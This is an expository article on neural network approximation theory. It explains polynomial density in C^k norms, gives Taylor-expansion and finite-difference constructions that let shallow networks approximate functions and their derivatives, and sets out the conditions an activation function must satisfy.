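# Approximating functions and their derivatives with neural networks: polynomial density in C^k and the Taylor-expansion proofs of the 1990s

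## What does it mean to approximate a function together with its derivatives?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers that takes a list of d numbers as input and combines many copies of one simple building block to produce an output. Approximation theory studies how well simple functions can stand in for complicated ones, and some of its results describe which functions a network can come close to, given enough building blocks. The best-known results concern only a function's values. A smaller group, mostly from the early 1990s, also covers its derivatives (its slopes, curvature and so on) up to some chosen order k. One family of proofs in that group uses polynomials and the Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function near a point as a polynomial plus a small remainder.

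### Shallow networks and density

Most of these theorems are about shallow networks, which have a single hidden layer. A shallow network with N neurons computes

g(x) = Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to N.

Each neuron computes a weighted sum w·x of the inputs, adds a number b (the bias) and applies the activation function σ, a function of one variable that is the same for every neuron. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by a coefficient a and adds the results. The w and b are the inner weights, and the a are the outer weights. Training adjusts all of these weights but not σ. Common choices of σ include the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, t), which has a kink at zero.

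Whether a network is close to a target function f depends on the region of inputs and the measure of error. The region is a compact set K, which *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) defines as closed and bounded. One example is the cube of points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, including its faces. The region needs to be bounded because the output of a finite sum of logistic neurons is bounded, so no such network stays close to f(x) = x on the whole real line, though one can from −1,000 to 1,000. The usual measure of error is the uniform norm, the largest value of |f(x) − g(x)| for x in K, where g is the function the network computes.

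A set of functions is dense if, for every target f, every compact K and every error ε > 0, some member of the set lies within ε of f on K. Machine learning researchers call this property "universal approximation", as *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) points out. Polynomials also have it, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes, and the proofs below rely partly on them.

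Three papers from 1989, by George Cybenko, by Ken-ichi Funahashi, and by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, established density for shallow networks with S-shaped activation functions. Networks seemed to fit almost anything people tried them on, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) wanted partly to find out whether this reflected a real capability or just selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) removed the S-shape requirement by proving that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function σ will do.

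The sharp form of the density result came from Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. When σ is continuous, shallow networks are dense for every σ except the polynomials. One direction is easy. Neurons that apply a polynomial of degree n can only add up to another polynomial of degree at most n in the inputs, no matter how many of them there are, so these networks can't come close to every target. The other direction is harder to prove, and part of the proof is a technique that also handles derivatives.

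### Close in value, far apart in slope

Take any smooth function f of one variable and add a small, fast ripple to it:

g(x) = f(x) + sin(m²x)/m.

The function g(x) = f(x) + sin(m²x)/m differs from f by at most 1/m, because the sine stays between −1 and 1. The derivative of the added term is m·cos(m²x), so the slopes of f and g differ by up to m, and their second derivatives differ by up to m³. Raising m from 10 to 100 reduces the maximum difference in values from 0.1 to 0.01, but increases the maximum difference in slopes from 10 to 100 and in second derivatives from a thousand to a million. As m grows, g therefore converges to f in the uniform norm while the maximum difference between their slopes grows without bound.

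A network can easily contain such a ripple. If σ is the sine, the ripple is a single neuron with inner weight m² and outer weight 1/m. A logistic neuron with the same weights has a similar effect near x = 0. It changes the values by less than 1/m but the slope at x = 0 by m/4. For m = 100, the values change by less than 0.01 and the slope by 25. Checking only that the values are right to within 0.01 therefore cannot rule out this neuron.

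Some proofs of the values-only theorem even produce networks whose slopes don't approximate the function's slope. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) begins with one of the easiest. If f is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and is nowhere steeper than C, we can cut the interval into C/ε equal pieces (rounded up) and give each piece one neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 where the piece begins. The first neuron's outer weight is f(0), and each later one's is the change in f since the previous jump. The sum is a staircase that stays within ε of f. For f(x) = x and ε = 0.01, this takes 100 neurons. But the staircase has slope 0 between jumps, where f has slope 1, and it has no slope at the jumps. Using a million neurons would reduce the error in the values to a millionth, but the slope between jumps would still be off by 1.

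Closeness does carry over from derivatives to values. If two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 agree at one point, and their slopes differ by at most ε everywhere, then their values also differ by at most ε everywhere, because the gap between them grows at a rate of at most ε. Controlling the derivatives is the stronger requirement because differentiation magnifies rapid oscillations, while integration shrinks them.

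### Norms that include derivatives

A function of several inputs has many partial derivatives, which mathematicians label with multi-indices. A multi-index α = (α₁, …, α_d) is a list of d nonnegative integers giving the number of times to differentiate in each input. Its order |α| is the sum of the entries, and D^α f is the resulting partial derivative. With two inputs, α = (2, 1) means differentiating twice in x₁ and once in x₂, a derivative of order 3. When every entry is zero, D^α f is f itself.

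A function belongs to C^k if all its partial derivatives up to order k exist and are continuous. The C^k norm of f on K is the largest absolute value that f or any of those derivatives takes there:

‖f‖ = max over |α| ≤ k of the largest |D^α f(x)| for x in K.

The C^k norm of f − g is the worst error anywhere in K, in the values or in any derivative up to order k. When k = 0, this is the uniform norm. For two inputs and k = 2, the approximation must match six functions at once: f, its two first derivatives and its three second derivatives. For ten inputs, it must match 66. In the ripple example with m = 100, on any interval long enough to contain a full ripple, the error is 0.01 in the C^0 norm, 100 in the C^1 norm and a million in the C^2 norm.

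Sobolev norms also include derivatives, but they usually measure average error, whereas the C^k norm measures the largest error. A Sobolev norm raises the absolute error in each derivative to a power p, integrates over the inputs, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Hornik also allows a weighting, so that inputs that occur often count more. Averaging reduces the effect of rare errors. If the slope is wrong by 1 on a stretch of length 0.0001 and right on the rest of a unit interval, the largest slope error is 1 but the root-mean-square error is only 0.01. The ripple's slope is wrong almost everywhere, so its error remains large after averaging. Over the interval from 0 to 2π, its root-mean-square slope error is m/√2, or about 71 for m = 100.

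Sobolev norms also apply to some functions that are not differentiable at every point. The function |x| has slope −1 to the left of zero, slope 1 to the right and none at zero. Integrating those slopes still recovers |x| up to a constant, so they serve as its derivative in a generalised, or weak, sense. The staircase has no such derivative, since integrating its zero slope gives a constant and loses the jumps. On a compact set, the Sobolev error is at most a fixed multiple of the C^k error, so a small C^k error guarantees a small Sobolev error. The multiple depends only on p, the total weight on the inputs and the number of derivatives. Hornik uses this bound to pass from the C^k norm to the Sobolev norm.

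### Why anyone wanted the derivatives

Hornik gives robotics and signal processing as typical cases, and adds statistics and econometrics. A robot arm has to learn smooth movements, and smoothness depends on velocity and acceleration, the first and second derivatives of position. A network could reproduce the arm's path to within a millimetre and still make the motors jerk violently if its output had a ripple like the one above.

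In signal processing, derivatives matter for modeling chaotic time series. A chaotic system magnifies small differences between starting points, and the derivative of the map that carries the system from one moment to the next determines how fast it does so. A model that matched the map's values but not its derivatives would therefore give a wrong estimate of how chaotic the system is. *On Learning the Derivatives of an Unknown Mapping With Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Gallant and White, 1992) used a network to recover such a map from a record of the system's successive states. In economics, many of the quantities of interest are themselves derivatives, such as the response of demand to a small change in price. *Neural network representation and learning of mappings and their derivatives* (White, Hornik and colleagues, 1991) added control and sensitivity analysis to these applications.

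The main use of approximating a function together with its derivatives today is solving differential equations with neural networks, where the equation is a condition on the derivatives. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen, 2019) gives this as a reason to study Sobolev-type errors.

### The two theorems side by side

Hornik's 1991 paper contains both a values-only theorem and a version with derivatives, in nearly the same form.

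| | Values only | Values and derivatives up to order k |
|---|---|---|
| Target f | continuous | in C^k |
| Activation function σ | continuous, bounded, not constant | in C^k, bounded, not constant |
| Guarantee for every compact K and every ε > 0 | some shallow network g has f − g below ε in the uniform norm on K | some shallow network g has f − g below ε in the C^k norm on K |

Setting k = 0 turns the right-hand column into the left-hand one. The added condition on σ is needed because a network gets its smoothness from its neurons, and the C^k norm is undefined for a network without k derivatives. Berzal restates the derivative theorem for any continuous, bounded and nonconstant σ, but these conditions are too weak. For example, let σ be a ramp that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. Every network of these neurons is piecewise linear, and the only ones without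 kinks are straight lines or planes, so these networks cannot approximate curved targets arbitrarily closely in the C^1 norm. Hornik's theorem also doesn't cover the ReLU, which is kinked and unbounded.

The results in both columns guarantee only that a suitable network exists for each ε. They don't give the number of neurons in it, a point Mukherjee and Talukdar make about density results in general.

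Hornik's proof assumes that some target cannot be approximated and derives a contradiction. The two-step argument is closer to a construction. Leshno and colleagues used a form of it for values, and *Semiglobal optimal feedback stabilization of autonomous systems via deep neural network approximation* (2020), a paper on control theory, works through a version for first derivatives. The first step is to choose a polynomial p within ε/2 of the target in the C^k norm, which is always possible because polynomials are dense in that norm too. The second step is to choose a network within ε/2 of p in the same norm. For a single input x, this is possible because the Taylor expansion of σ(wx + b) in powers of w contains every power of x. A finite difference, meaning a weighted sum of neurons whose inner weights lie a small step h apart, isolates any chosen power, up to an error that vanishes as h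 shrinks. By the triangle inequality, the network is then within ε of the target, in its values and in every partial derivative up to order k.

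## Why can polynomials approximate a function and all its derivatives at once?

In 1885, Karl Weierstrass proved that any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval can be approximated by a polynomial to within any chosen error ε. Pinkus (2005), in *Density in Approximation Theory*, counts this among the first significant density results. The theorem guarantees that the polynomial's values are close to the function's, but not that their derivatives are close. The two-step argument therefore needs a stronger result, that polynomials are dense in the C^k norm on every compact set K.

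The C^k version doesn't follow immediately, because two polynomials can be close in value but have very different slopes. The Chebyshev polynomial Tₙ, which has degree n and satisfies Tₙ(cos θ) = cos nθ, stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1] but has slope n² at x = 1. Adding Tₙ(x)/n to a polynomial therefore changes its values on that interval by at most 1/n but changes its slope at x = 1 by n. A proof has to choose a polynomial whose derivatives also approximate those of the function.

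### One input: approximate the highest derivative, then integrate

With one input, we can start from the highest derivative and work down. If f is in C^k on a closed, bounded interval, its k-th derivative is continuous, so by Weierstrass's theorem some polynomial q is within ε of it. Integrate q k times, each time choosing the constant of integration so that the result agrees with the corresponding derivative of f at a fixed point c. This gives a polynomial p whose k-th derivative is q. If every point of the interval is within L of c, the error is at most εL in the derivative of order k − 1, εL²/2 in the one below, and εL^k/k! in f itself. On [−1, 1] with c = 0, L is 1 and none of these errors exceeds ε.

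Take f(x) = x|x| on [−1, 1], which is x² to the right of zero and −x² to the left. Its slope is 2|x|, which is continuous but has a kink at zero, so f is in C^1 but not in C^2. For k = 1 we need a polynomial close to 2|x|. The polynomial x² + 1/8 is never more than 1/8 away from |x|: it is 1/8 too high at x = 0 and x = ±1, and 1/8 too low at x = ±1/2. Doubling it gives 2x² + 1/4, which is within 0.25 of the slope of f. Since f(0) = 0, we integrate from zero and get

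p(x) = 2x³/3 + x/4.

| x | f(x) | p(x) | Error in value | Slope of f | Slope of p | Error in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.723 | 0.622 | 0.101 | 1.7 | 1.695 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.083 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.25 |

The largest error in slope is 0.25, and the largest error in value is about 0.10, near x = ±0.85. The general bound on the error in value was also 0.25. The actual error is smaller because the slope error changes sign and partly cancels when integrated.

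Reducing both errors takes a better polynomial for |x|, and the same function is the key to a well-known proof of Weierstrass's theorem. Henri Lebesgue published it in 1898 as a 23-year-old student. As Pinkus explains, Lebesgue noticed that every continuous function on an interval is close to a polygonal line, and that every polygonal line is a combination of shifted copies of |x|. It is therefore enough to approximate |x| on an interval around zero. Writing |x| as the square root of 1 − (1 − x²) and expanding the root gives

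|x| = 1 − (1 − x²)/2 − (1 − x²)²/8 − (1 − x²)³/16 − …

The partial sums of this series are polynomials that converge uniformly to |x| on [−1, 1]. They converge slowly. The terms shown give a polynomial of degree 6 that is still off by 5/16 at x = 0, whereas the quadratic x² + 1/8 is never off by more than 1/8 on the interval. Lebesgue's argument, applied directly to f, guarantees a good approximation only to the values of f, because the polygonal lines it uses have kinks. To approximate the derivatives up to order k as well, we can apply the argument to the k-th derivative and integrate the resulting polynomial k times.

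### Why integration doesn't carry over directly to several inputs

With two inputs and k = 1, there are two slopes to match, ∂f/∂x₁ and ∂f/∂x₂. Weierstrass's theorem also holds for several inputs, so we can find polynomials q₁ and q₂ close to these slopes, respectively. But we need a single polynomial p whose partial derivatives are q₁ and q₂. Differentiating p in x₁ and then x₂ gives the same result as the reverse order, so such a p exists only if ∂q₁/∂x₂ = ∂q₂/∂x₁. Polynomials chosen separately usually don't satisfy this equation.

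This can fail even for f = 0. On the unit square, q₁ = εx₂ and q₂ = 0 are both within ε of the true partial derivatives, which are zero. If p had q₁ and q₂ as its partial derivatives, q₂ = 0 would mean that p doesn't depend on x₂. Then ∂p/∂x₁ couldn't depend on x₂ either, but q₁ does.

One could instead approximate the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ and integrate it once in each input, after dealing with the values of f on the axes. But this uses a second derivative to control the first derivatives, and a function in C^1 may not have a second derivative. For d inputs and derivatives up to order k, the method needs a derivative of order dk. For ten inputs and k = 2, that is order 20.

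### Averaging with a polynomial kernel

One proof uses convolution, works for any number of inputs, and needs only k derivatives. Convolution replaces a function's value at x with a weighted average of its values around x, where a second function, the kernel, sets the weights. If the kernel is a polynomial, the average is also a polynomial in x, at least on K.

Let f be a C^k function on the whole of d-dimensional space, and let h be a smooth function that equals 1 on K and slightly beyond it, and 0 outside some large ball. The product F = hf has k continuous derivatives, agrees with f on and around K, and has compact support, meaning that it vanishes outside a bounded region. After rescaling the inputs, K and the region where F is nonzero both fit inside one ball of radius 1/2, so the difference x − y has length at most 1 for any x in K and any y where F is nonzero.

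The kernel is

Lₙ(z) = cₙ(1 − |z|²)ⁿ when |z| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

Here |z| is the length of z, and the constant cₙ makes the total weight equal to 1. As n grows, the weight concentrates around z = 0. With one input and n = 100, the kernel at a distance of 0.3 from the centre is already less than a ten-thousandth of its peak. Edmund Landau used the one-variable version in his own proof of Weierstrass's theorem. The approximation is

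pₙ(x) = ∫ F(y) Lₙ(x − y) dy.

For x in K, x − y always lies in the unit ball, so only the polynomial part of the kernel enters the integral. Expanding (1 − |x − y|²)ⁿ gives a polynomial in the coordinates of x, of total degree at most 2n, whose coefficients depend on y. Integrating over y turns those coefficients into constants, so pₙ is a polynomial on K.

For the derivatives, substitute z = x − y, which gives pₙ(x) = ∫ F(x − z) Lₙ(z) dz. Now x appears only inside F, so differentiating pₙ means differentiating F:

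D^α pₙ(x) = ∫ D^α F(x − z) Lₙ(z) dz, for every |α| ≤ k.

This is a standard rule for convolutions, and *$L^2$-Theory for nonlocal operators on domains* (2024) gives it for a smooth factor with compact support. Here F has only k derivatives, so the rule applies up to order k. Each partial derivative of pₙ is therefore a weighted average of the same partial derivative of F. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so pₙ is nowhere steeper on K in any direction than F is at its steepest, which excludes ripples like the Chebyshev one.

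The averages converge to D^α F. Since D^α F is continuous and vanishes outside a bounded region, for any ε > 0 there is a distance δ over which it changes by at most ε/2. The part of the average from within δ of x therefore contributes an error of at most ε/2. If M is the largest absolute value of D^α F, the rest contributes at most 2M times the kernel's weight beyond δ, which goes to zero as n grows. There are finitely many derivatives up to order k, so a single large n works for all of them. Setting k = 0 gives Weierstrass's theorem for d inputs.

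In his original proof, Weierstrass extended f beyond the interval, convolved it with a Gaussian (a bell curve) and cut off the power series of the result. Power series can be differentiated term by term, so his method extends to derivatives with very little change. Later work on networks tends to take polynomial density in C^k as known. For example, *Semiglobal optimal feedback stabilization of autonomous systems via deep neural network approximation* cites a 1967 textbook by François Trèves for the case k = 1.

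### Bernstein polynomials

Sergei Bernstein found a more explicit construction in 1912. For a function f on [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree n uses only the values of f at n + 1 equally spaced points:

Bₙ(f; x) = Σ f(m/n) · C(n, m) · x^m (1 − x)^(n−m), with m running from 0 to n,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of n. Bernstein's proof was probabilistic. Toss a coin n times, with probability x of heads each time, and let m be the number of heads. Bₙ(f; x) is the average of f(m/n) over all outcomes. For large n, the fraction m/n is usually close to x, so the average is close to f(x).

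Differentiating the formula and collecting terms gives

Bₙ′(f; x) = Σ n[f((m+1)/n) − f(m/n)] · C(n−1, m) · x^m (1 − x)^(n−1−m), with m running from 0 to n − 1.

The quantity n[f((m+1)/n) − f(m/n)] is the average slope of f between two neighbouring points. The slope of the Bernstein polynomial at x is an average of these slopes, weighted by coin-tossing probabilities that concentrate near x. It therefore converges to f′(x) for the same reason that the polynomial's values converge to f(x). Differentiating k times gives repeated differences of f, which are averages of its k-th derivative, multiplied by a factor that tends to 1 as n grows.

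The nth Bernstein polynomial of f(x) = x² is x² + x(1 − x)/n, so the largest errors on [0, 1] are 1/(4n) in value, 1/n in slope and 2/n in the second derivative. All three go to zero together as n grows, but slowly. With n = 100 they are still 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.02.

For several inputs, the construction uses a grid of points in the unit cube and multiplies the one-variable weights together. *Bernstein Polynomials and n-Copulas* (2009) handles the first derivatives by expanding f to first order around x. The linear part of the expansion contributes exactly ∂f/∂x₁ to the polynomial's derivative in x₁, and the remainder vanishes in the limit. *On convergence of partial derivatives of multivariate Bernstein polynomials* (2015) covers derivatives of every order. If f has k continuous derivatives, all the polynomials' partial derivatives up to order k converge uniformly to those of f on the cube.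 An appendix to *Reversible Coalescing-Fragmentating Wasserstein Dynamics on the Real Line* (2017) replaces f(x) with f(2Mx − M) to work on a cube with coordinates from −M to M.

Bernstein polynomials approximate a function and its derivatives simultaneously. Attali and Pagès (1997) used this to derive the same property for shallow neural networks, as Beknazaryan (2022) points out in *Shallow neural network representation of polynomials*.

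### Nachbin's theorem

Many other sets of functions are dense for the same reason as polynomials. Polynomials form an algebra, meaning that sums, products and constant multiples of polynomials are also polynomials. Marshall Stone proved in 1937 that an algebra of continuous functions on a compact set is dense in the uniform norm if it meets two conditions, a result known as the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. The algebra must separate points, that is, for any two different points some member must take different values there, and at every point some member must be nonzero. Both conditions are also necessary. Polynomials meet them because the coordinates separate points and the constant 1 is nonzero everywhere.

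These conditions aren't enough for derivatives. The algebra generated by 1 and x³ on [−1, 1] consists of all polynomials in x³. Since x³ is strictly increasing, the algebra separates points, and its members can approximate the values of any continuous function on the interval as closely as we like. But every member has the form q(x³), where q is a polynomial, so its slope is 3x²q′(x³), which is zero at x = 0. The function f(x) = x has slope 1 there, so every member has a slope error of 1 at that point, however closely it matches the values of f.

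Leopoldo Nachbin found the missing condition in 1949, which is that at every point x and for every nonzero direction v, some function in the algebra has a nonzero derivative at x in the direction v. An algebra of C^k functions that satisfies this condition and Stone's two is dense, with all derivatives up to order k. Schmocker and Teichmann (2026) state this theorem in *Weighted universal approximation of differentiable maps on infinite-dimensional manifolds* and use it to study neural networks. The theorem applies on manifolds, which are curved spaces such as a sphere, where v ranges over the tangent directions at x. Buffe, Duca and Parada (2026), in *Saturation on compact manifolds via Stone-Weierstrass type theorem, and forced nonlinear PDEs*, give a version for smooth functions on compact manifolds, with or without a boundary. In their version the algebra contains the constants, and the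 conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

With several inputs, an algebra is not dense in C^k for k ≥ 1 if all its members have slope zero in the same direction at even one point. On a square centred at the origin, the algebra generated by 1, x₁ and x₂³ separates points and can match slopes in the x₁ direction, but every member has slope zero in the x₂ direction along the line x₂ = 0. Density also depends on the region. The polynomials in x³ are dense in C^k for every k on the interval [1, 2], because the slope of x³ is at least 3 there.

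A condition on first derivatives is enough for derivatives of every order because it lets us change coordinates. On a compact region, Nachbin's conditions allow us to pick finitely many members g₁, …, g_m of the algebra so that the map from x to (g₁(x), …, g_m(x)) sends different points to different places and doesn't flatten any direction. We can then rewrite f as a C^k function of g₁, …, g_m and approximate that function by an ordinary polynomial in m variables. Substituting the g's back in gives a member of the algebra, and by the chain rule its derivatives are close to those of f. For x³, the rewriting step fails because, in terms of t = x³, the function f(x) = x becomes the cube root of t, which has infinite slope at t = 0.

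Nachbin's theorem applies directly to shallow networks whose activation function is the exponential. The product of two such neurons is again a neuron, because e^a·e^b = e^(a+b), so the networks form an algebra. Hornik notes that the Stone–Weierstrass theorem then gives density for function values. Nachbin's theorem gives it for derivatives of every order as well, since the derivative of e^(v·x) in any nonzero direction v is |v|²e^(v·x), which is never zero. Logistic networks don't form an algebra, because the square of a logistic neuron isn't a finite sum of logistic neurons. For them, and for most other activation functions, a proof has to show separately that the networks can approximate polynomials.

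### Which regions allow it

The convolution proof assumed that f is in C^k on the whole space, but f only needs to be in C^k on an open set containing K. Hornik uses the same cutoff as above. He multiplies f by a smooth function that equals 1 on K and 0 outside the open set, and defines the product to be 0 there. The result is in C^k on the whole space and agrees with f on K.

Polynomial approximation can fail if the error must stay small all the way to the edge of an open region. The function 1/x has derivatives of every order on the interval (0, 1), but it is unbounded there and every polynomial is bounded, so the error is always infinite. On [0.01, 1], polynomials can approximate 1/x and its derivatives as closely as desired.

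Bounded functions can fail too. Hornik's counterexample uses a region made of two intervals, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), with f equal to 0 on the first and 1 on the second. All of f's derivatives exist and are zero throughout the region. But any function g that is continuous on the whole line has a single value at 0, which is at least 1/2 away from either 0 or 1, so g misses f by at least 1/2 near the gap. This applies to every polynomial and every network with a continuous activation function. Integrating f's derivative doesn't recover the jump, because the derivative is zero on both sides of it. If the gap were wider, say from −0.1 to 0.1, a smooth ramp across it would extend f to the whole line, and polynomials could approximate f and all its derivatives.

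This can happen even when the region is in one piece. For example, if a flat ring is cut along one radius, the angle f around the ring runs from 0 on one side of the cut to 2π on the other. This f is smooth and bounded on the cut ring, but any continuous function on the plane differs from it by at least π next to the cut.

Each case depends on whether f extends to a C^k function on the whole space. The ring and the two intervals both lie on two sides of part of their boundary, and for Sobolev norms Hornik lists conditions that rule this out. One is that the region is star-shaped, meaning that every ray from some central point meets the boundary exactly once, as it does for cubes and balls. If we measure x from that centre and take t slightly below 1, the function f(tx) is defined slightly past the boundary and is close to f inside it, so the cutoff works again.

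## How can a layer of neurons imitate a polynomial?

Once a polynomial approximates the target in the C^k norm, we still need a shallow network that approximates the polynomial in the same norm. Every neuron already contains the powers of x. For one input, the Taylor expansion of a smooth activation function σ around the bias b is

σ(wx + b) = σ(b) + σ′(b)wx + σ″(b)w²x²/2 + σ‴(b)w³x³/6 + …

A neuron's Taylor expansion contains all the powers of x, and each comes with the same power of the inner weight w. Neurons with different inner weights therefore contain the powers in different proportions, so a suitable weighted sum of them cancels all the low powers except one.

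### Differentiating with respect to the weight

To isolate x^p, hold x fixed and treat the neuron as a function of w. By the chain rule, each differentiation in w brings out another factor of x:

(d/dw)^p σ(wx + b) = x^p σ^(p)(wx + b),

where σ^(p) is the p-th derivative of σ. At w = 0, the right-hand side is x^p σ^(p)(b). The factor σ^(p)(b) doesn't depend on x, so if it isn't zero, dividing by it leaves exactly x^p.

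We can approximate a derivative in w with finite differences, which are themselves networks. For p = 1, the expression [σ(hx + b) − σ(b)]/h has two neurons, with inner weights h and 0 and outer weights 1/h and −1/h. It tends to σ′(b)x as the step size h shrinks. Leshno and colleagues repeat this argument to show that every higher derivative in w is also a limit of networks, so shallow networks can approximate every power of x. Their proof covers only function values and doesn't give the error for a particular h. To find that error, we can write out the finite difference and expand it with Taylor's theorem.

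### The square from three softplus neurons

The softplus function, s(t) = log(1 + e^t), is a smooth version of the ReLU. It is close to 0 when t is very negative and close to t when t is large. Its expansion around zero is

s(t) = log 2 + t/2 + t²/8 − t⁴/192 + …

Take three neurons with inner weights h, 0 and −h, all with bias 0. Adding s(hx) and s(−hx) cancels the term t/2, and subtracting 2s(0) removes the constant. This leaves h²x²/4 − h⁴x⁴/96 + …, so multiplying by 4/h² gives

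[s(hx) − 2s(0) + s(−hx)]·4/h² = x² − h²x⁴/24 + …

Differentiating this expansion term by term gives the network's slope, 2x − h²x³/6 + …, and its second derivative, 2 − h²x²/2 + …. On [−1, 1], the errors are largest at x = ±1, where to leading order they are h²/24 in value, h²/6 in slope and h²/2 in the second derivative.

The exact errors are also easy to compute because the network simplifies to (8/h²) log cosh(hx/2). Its first derivative is (4/h) tanh(hx/2) and its second derivative is 2/cosh²(hx/2).

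| h | Value: h²/24 | Value: exact | Slope: h²/6 | Slope: exact | Second derivative: h²/2 | Second derivative: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0417 | 0.0391 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.5 | 0.427 |
| 0.1 | 0.000417 | 0.000416 | 0.00167 | 0.00167 | 0.005 | 0.00499 |
| 0.01 | 0.00000417 | 0.00000417 | 0.0000167 | 0.0000167 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At h = 1, the leading-order estimate is about 7% too high for the value, 10% for the slope and 17% for the second derivative. At h = 0.1, it is within 0.2% for all three. Each further tenfold reduction in h reduces all the errors a hundredfold, with the same three neurons.

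As x runs from −1 to 1, the input to each neuron stays between −h and h. When h is small, softplus is almost a parabola on this interval. The network cancels the parabola's constant and linear terms and scales up the remaining quadratic term, which is why the outer weights grow as h shrinks.

The approximation fails far from zero. With h = 0.1, the network's value at x = 10 is 96.1 instead of 100, and for larger x it grows roughly linearly rather than quadratically. A larger region requires a smaller h. With h = 0.01, the error at x = 10 is about 0.04.

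### Higher powers and their derivatives

The same idea works for any power. De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021), in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks*, use the central finite difference, which for a general bias b is

G(x) = Σ (−1)^i C(p, i) σ((p/2 − i)hx + b) / (h^p σ^(p)(b)), with i running from 0 to p.

This is a shallow network with p + 1 neurons, all with bias b. Their inner weights are h apart and symmetric around zero, and their outer weights are binomial coefficients with alternating signs, divided by h^p σ^(p)(b). For p = 2, b = 0 and the softplus activation function, it is the network above. *Approximation with SiLU Networks* (2025) uses alternating binomial coefficients in the same way for the SiLU activation function, t/(1 + e^(−t)).

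Write c for the number p/2 − i that belongs to each neuron. Expanding every neuron in its Taylor series, we find that the coefficient of x^l in G contains the factor

Σ (−1)^i C(p, i) c^l.

This is what we get by taking differences of the polynomial t^l between neighbouring points p times in a row. Each round of differences lowers the degree by one, so the result is 0 when l is less than p, and p! when l = p. When l = p + 1, it is 0 again, because the terms for i and p − i cancel. The first error term therefore comes from l = p + 2, and G expands to

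G(x) = x^p + (p/24) · (σ^(p+2)(b)/σ^(p)(b)) · h²x^(p+2) + …

If σ has p + 2 continuous derivatives, Taylor's theorem bounds everything after x^p by a constant times h² on any bounded interval.

For the C^k norm, the derivatives in x must converge too. Taylor's theorem usually writes the remainder using a derivative of σ at some intermediate point, and that point moves as x changes, so we can't just differentiate the remainder as if the point were fixed. De Ryck and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating the network first and expanding afterwards. After m differentiations in x, a neuron σ(chx + b) becomes

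(ch)^m σ^(m)(chx + b).

Expanding σ^(m) around b gives a term in x^(l−m) with a factor of c^m from the differentiation and c^(l−m) from the expansion, which multiply to c^l. The sums over the neurons are therefore the same as before and cancel in the same way. This leaves the m-th derivative of x^p plus an error of order h². If m is greater than p, the derivative of x^p is zero, and the network's derivative also shrinks to zero, provided σ has enough derivatives.

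The ripple sin(m²x)/m from the first section had the inner weight m², so each differentiation multiplied its size by m². Here the inner weights shrink with h, and differentiating the leading error term, which is proportional to h²x^(p+2), multiplies its maximum size on [−1, 1] by at most p + 2. The errors in the value and the derivatives therefore shrink at the same rate.

For tanh on [−M, M] with b = 0 and p odd, De Ryck and colleagues prove that the error in any derivative up to order p + 1 is at most (2(p + 2)pM)^(p+3) · h². The bound has explicit constants for every odd power, but it is very loose. For x³ on [−1, 1] it is 729 million times h², whereas the derivatives of the leading error term, h²x⁵, are at most 120h² up to order 4.

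### What the activation function must satisfy

The construction divides by σ^(p)(b), so for each power p we need a point b where the p-th derivative of σ isn't zero. Every smooth function that isn't a polynomial has such a point. If σ^(p) were zero everywhere, integrating p times would show that σ is a polynomial of degree less than p.

The same b can work for all the powers. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) credits this result to Corominas and Balaguer (1954) and Donoghue (1969). The idea of the proof is to suppose instead that at every point of the line some derivative of σ is zero. For each order, the points where that derivative is zero form a closed set, and these sets together cover the line. Baire's theorem implies that one of the sets contains an interval, so σ is a polynomial there. Applying the theorem again to the points where such intervals meet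 shows that all the pieces belong to the same polynomial.

An unlucky choice of b can still make some powers unavailable. The expansion of tanh around zero is

tanh t = t − t³/3 + 2t⁵/15 − …

Because tanh is an odd function, meaning that tanh(−t) = −tanh t, its derivatives of even order are zero at b = 0, and its Taylor series there has only odd powers. Any sum of tanh neurons with zero biases is also odd, so it takes opposite values at x = 1 and x = −1. Since x² equals 1 at both points, such a network differs from x² by at least 1 at one of them. Leshno and colleagues make the same point with sine neurons, which can't approximate the cosine on [−1, 1] unless they have biases.

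Odd powers cause no such trouble. For p = 3 and b = 0, the central difference has four tanh neurons, which combine in pairs:

[3 tanh(hx/2) − tanh(3hx/2)]/h³ = x³ − h²x⁵ + …

Softplus, by contrast, has no odd powers above t in its Taylor expansion around zero, so neurons with zero bias can approximate x² and x⁴ but not x³.

Moving b fixes both problems. The second derivative of tanh is −2 tanh(b)(1 − tanh² b), which is nonzero for every b except 0. The third derivative is zero at b ≈ ±0.66, so those points give x² but not x³. Each derivative of tanh is a polynomial in tanh b and has only finitely many zeros. Nearly every b therefore avoids the zeros of all the derivatives, and any such b works for every power.

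De Ryck and colleagues keep b = 0 for the odd powers and derive the even ones from them. For example,

x² = [(x + α)³ − (x − α)³ − 2α³]/(6α)

for any α > 0, so two shifted copies of the cube network and a constant give the square. The shifts put nonzero biases back into the neurons. Similar formulas give the higher even powers one after another. They chose this route because they wanted explicit error bounds for all powers at once, and for that they needed a lower limit on the size of σ^(p)(b). At b = 0, the odd derivatives of tanh are all at least 1 in absolute value. At other points, the derivatives may all be nonzero, but De Ryck and colleagues had no explicit lower limit on them.

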